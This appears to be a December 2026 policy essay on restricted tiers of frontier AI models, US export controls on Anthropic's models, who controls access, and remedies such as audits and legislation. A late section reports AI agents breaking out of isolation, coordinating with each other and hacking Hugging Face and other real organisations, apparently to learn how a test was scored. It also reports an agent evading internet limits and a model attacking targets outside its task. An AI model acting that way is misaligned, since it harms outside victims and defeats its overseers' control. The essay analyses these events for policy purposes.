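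The defences she lists would take very different amounts of time. Companies that sell DNA could update their screening software within months of learning about a weakness. Rules that apply to every company would take longer, because countries would have to agree on them or pass their own laws. Governments can buy masks and expand disease monitoring without knowing which pathogen to expect, but building a monitoring network would probably take years.

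Vaccines are harder to prepare because scientists usually need to know the pathogen first. The first authorisation of a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine in a Western country came in December 2020, just under 11 months after the virus's genome was published. That was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating most people took much longer. A lead in AI can't shorten that wait by letting scientists study a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. It can give governments time to build factories and fund drugs that work against many viruses, but those projects also take years.

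If the lag in biology is similar to the general lag of roughly three to eight months, it is long enough to improve screening but too short for most other defences. A delay is therefore less useful than in hacking, where a developer can repair a flaw in days. A longer delay is also more valuable, because most defences need the extra time and a single successful attack could do so much harm.

### What they would buy in AI research

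Toner limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that people could adapt successfully to machines more capable than themselves, because they have long experience of adapting to criminals with dangerous tools but none with such machines.

In AI research, preparing would mean learning to supervise systems that do the research and agreeing on rules for their use. Companies can change their precautions quickly, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face. National laws often take years, and the nuclear example suggests that international rules could take decades to establish and enforce.

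Nobody knows how long the safety research would take. A programmer can test whether a patch stops an exploit, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI system can safely be trusted to build its successor. Without one, nobody can say whether a lead of three months or three years would be enough.

In AI research, the lead also works differently because the developer's own staff get the dangerous ability first. They can use the extra months to study the risks, but competition encourages them to build the next model instead. A developer that stops improving its models to work on safety loses about a month of its lead for every month it stops. The largest American companies have recently matched each other within weeks or months, so none of them could pause for long alone without falling behind. Unless the leading developers agree to slow down together, the buffer is therefore too short for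 new laws, and whether it is long enough for safety work is unknown.

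## Who controls the restricted tier, and what dangers does it create?

Whoever controls a restricted tier decides which defenders get access in the months before others catch up. Developers made that decision largely alone until June 2026, when the American government used export controls to cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. The government has since had a say in the most sensitive cases, mostly through voluntary agreements and an unpublished framework.

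### The June export controls

On 2 June, President Trump signed the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It asks officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The government would also help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this scheme authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

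Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality when they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone.

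The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the technique got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models and reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

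If that is right, the technique gave attackers nothing new, and the controls did little for security. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export office, told Congress the decision followed the government's own evaluation of the risks. He declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House.

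On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. About 100 organisations got the model back, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, was still blocked, which suggests that the government trusted a list of known users more than it trusted Anthropic's classifiers.

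Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. This classifier lowered Fable's programming score in Mercor's tests. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

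Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the case for removing Fable 5 altogether looks weaker, though CAISI may have reached this view only after the controls began.

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman calling this "bad news", and cites an Axios report that the government approved a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

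### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said they don't need to approve these letters.

Lutnick's letter cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter applied much more broadly, to people from every country.

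It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export.

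The government could argue that a model's answers give the technology away, because a foreign developer can use them to distill the model. The Harvard essay doubts this. The regulations do not treat handing over a compiled program as giving away the technology behind it, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from the program. The comparison with compiled programs may understate the problem, because Anthropic says Chinese companies have distilled Claude on a large scale. Still, that is more a reason for Congress to change the law than a reason to read the current law so broadly.

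Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the question.

In mid-November, the Commerce Department's export office issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers in other countries (BIS, 2026). The rule covers computing power, not models. But according to the law firm WilmerHale, it appears to claim wider authority over remote services than the department had before (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The government might therefore be more ready to restrict remote use of a model again.

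### Who decides now

On paper, developers still make most of the decisions. The table combines the executive order with the rules of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which models the voluntary scheme covers | The director of the National Security Agency, using classified tests |
| Whether and when to release a model | The developer, after voluntary talks with the government |
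| Who gets a covered model early | The developer, with the government's help |
| Who gets Anthropic's two lower levels of access for hacking | Anthropic |
| Who gets the highest level | Anthropic, with the US government |
| Who loses access after breaking the rules | Anthropic, at its sole discretion |

In practice, the government may have more influence than this. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cites unnamed sources who said companies would need explicit approval for their partners. A White House official denied giving approvals and said companies decide the timing and scope of a release.

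Both accounts could be accurate, because a company may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his office has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's pathway. A few days after Anthropic received its letter, a reader would have had good reason to doubt the order's promise of no licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order had created an involuntary approval system from the start.

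The government reportedly finished the scheme's rules in early August but kept them secret. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still couldn't tell which models the scheme covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

Since October, the main changes have been the November rule on chips, three bills in Congress, and deadlines for the voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House in September. None of them yet gives an applicant or a foreign government a right to use a restricted model.

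### Dependence on a few American companies

The June order cut off allies as completely as rivals. Australian security agencies and Australians working on AI in the United States lost access to Mythos, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". In July, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington was deciding which NATO members could use models such as Mythos.

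Private companies got less warning than governments might expect from an ally. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that a company could depend on Fable 5 through a sales or programming tool that automatically sends it requests. Even companies with only American staff lost the service.

Most customers could switch models, since Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models kept working, but defenders who needed Mythos to build exploits had fewer alternatives. Anthropic restored Mythos to American organisations first, and on 1 July it was still discussing access for its foreign partners with the government. Open-weight models are only months behind in hacking, so even a two-month wait could use up much of a foreign defender's head start.

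Caution about foreign access is reasonable, however, because each additional country brings more people who could misuse a model or lose control of an account. David Wroe of the Australian organisation Good Ancestors wants his country to be first in line for access but accepts that American companies and officials need to be careful. The dependence is also temporary, because a government without access can use an open-weight model once one catches up. This does little for defence, though, because attackers can download the same model on the same day.

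Cutting off allies could also shorten the lead that the restriction is meant to protect. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* argues that countries have a strong incentive to build their own leading models, or turn to less restrictive suppliers, if Washington limits their access. Saran (2026) draws a similar lesson for Britain in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. A new developer abroad could then publish its model's weights. But training a leading model is expensive, so most countries couldn't build one quickly.

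### Power for those inside the tier

Howard's warning about a gap between people with full models and everyone else applies to governments as well as companies. In *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, hightechir argues that early access becomes a competitive advantage when the government helps choose who gets it. The tests are classified, so a developer must approach the government to find out whether they cover its model.

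An administration that can block a company's revenue can also ask for concessions unrelated to safety. The James Madison Institute warned in May that officials could use this power to restrict free speech. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, imagines a president secretly giving a new model to one party's national committee before an election and refusing it to the other's. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened.

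Anthropic's earlier conflict with the government makes favouritism harder to rule out. In February, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to supply a model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Four months later, another department barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models, while OpenAI received only a request. This difference doesn't prove unfair treatment, because Anthropic had already released its model when the problem came to light and OpenAI hadn't yet released its own.

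Many critics of the process accept that a government needs the power to stop a dangerous release. The Center for American Progress writes that the June controls may have been legitimate. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Leaving the decision to developers would not remove the problem, because they have commercial interests and the public can't vote them out.

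The advantage also seems less durable than Howard feared, at least in hacking, where others have quickly matched individual abilities. But a few months of exclusive access could matter in an election or a conflict.

The secrecy is harder to justify than the power itself. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical limits that concern it, so that every developer would know whether they apply to its models. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* similarly proposes classified tests alongside a public measure of which models qualify for review.

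### What outsiders can check

Scientists normally test a claim by repeating the experiment, but they can't do this with a model they are not allowed to use. Even vetted users rarely get a version with every safeguard off. Developers have therefore produced or published most of the evidence about restricted tiers. In the dispute over the Amazon technique, for example, a scientist would need both the technique and Fable 5 as it was before the new classifier to check Anthropic's claim that the technique revealed nothing unusual.

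Developers can reasonably decline to publish everything, because a full description of a successful attack would help attackers. They can instead let a few trusted testers examine the model and report the results. Britain's AI Security Institute does this kind of testing and has produced much of the best public evidence on models' hacking ability.

In late September, however, the White House asked Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies to stop giving the institute new models. Anthropic then stopped its review of Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports the government's explanation that the developers are American and the United States should test their models first. It also cites a Politico report that the companies did not object.

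The White House reversed its decision in October after British lobbying, and the institute published results for two OpenAI models in December. The interruption was short, but it showed that even a respected tester depends on permission that a government can withdraw. Such a tester might hesitate to publish harsh findings, though there is no sign that the institute has held back.

Evaluators who work inside the companies could see more. The news agency ANI reported in September that Anthropic had committed to having such evaluators and that OpenAI had pledged to do the same. By December, OpenAI was allowing at least some form of this arrangement, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. The evaluators' findings would help outside scientists only if the evaluators could publish them without the company's approval.

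### Careful users, uncontrolled models

In July, AI models themselves created a danger that vetting is not designed to prevent, since vetting is meant to stop people from misusing a model. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says that on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, the company identified its agents as the likely attackers.

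METR later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to attack the company, so stricter checks on customers would not have helped.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents at the end of July. According to Anadolu Agency, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported.

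Restricted tiers could make such behaviour more likely, because vetted users get models with fewer safeguards. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation and switched off OpenAI's hacking classifiers. The Next Web reports that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The released version of Astra has further safeguards, so these rates don't show how often it would do this for a customer.

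Developers can train models to stay within authorised limits, and newer models seem to do this better. But at the rate OpenAI measured, even GPT-6 Cyber would attack systems outside the agreed test about seven times in 10,000, so customers also need to isolate and monitor it. OpenAI appears to recognise that training alone is not enough. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits.

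Vetting is still useful. If OpenAI published the same models without restrictions, many more people would run them, and few could improve on OpenAI's attempt to isolate them. But developers also need controls on the model itself, starting before they give anyone outside access.

### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main proposals addresses a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it would help with | Main drawback | Position in December 2026 |
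|---|---|---|---|
| Independent vetting | Favouritism towards certain customers | Could be slow, or come under the control of large developers | Developers still vet, with government review at the top |
| Appeal | Mistaken refusals and removals | Might take longer than the lead lasts | Rejected applicants to Anthropic can reapply after seven days |
| Access for allied governments | Dependence on Washington | More people who could leak or misuse a model | Britain can test new models again |
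| Audits | Claims that outsiders can't check | Companies choose and pay the auditors | Six companies have agreed to hire one |
| Limits on developers' own use | Incidents during training and testing | Slows a careful developer more than a careless one | Proposed in Congress |

An independent body could let an applicant prove its identity once instead of separately to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the White House may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards. If that organisation also vetted applicants, the largest companies might still control who gets access, unless outsiders held real power on its board.

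Appeals would need to be fast. If a testing firm lost access by mistake and waited four months for a hearing, attackers might have a comparable open-weight model by then. The body hearing the appeal could set a deadline of a few days and let the firm keep a lower level of access in the meantime. The executive order gives nobody a legal right against the government, so Congress would have to create a right to appeal officials' decisions. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule restrictions.

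It makes sense to treat allies' access for testing a model separately from their access for using it. Giving a new model to a few specialists at a government institute is much less risky than opening it to every agency and power company in the country. More governments will soon have such specialists. On 8 June, just before the export controls, Germany decided to create an AI security institute, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026). Australia recently announced one too. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants America's closest intelligence allies to get priority access to the models.

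The September accord provides for audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a form of self-regulation. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the month. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In addition, they agreed to announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways, the failure seen at Hugging Face. An auditor could check whether those controls exist and work, but may be reluctant to criticise a company that pays it.

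Legislation could make these checks compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to verify models.

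The draft SAFE AI Act goes further. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. It would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, require human oversight, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders. Of the proposed remedies, this comes closest to preventing another Hugging Face incident, but testing before deployment might not catch something that happens during the test, so the evaluators would also need to supervise how the company isolates its models.

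The bill's weakness is timing. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other rules would start only after 18 months, and the bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. At the recent pace, open-weight models could match today's restricted hacking models in less than nine months. Until the rules start, protection against another intrusion depends mainly on controls the developers run themselves.
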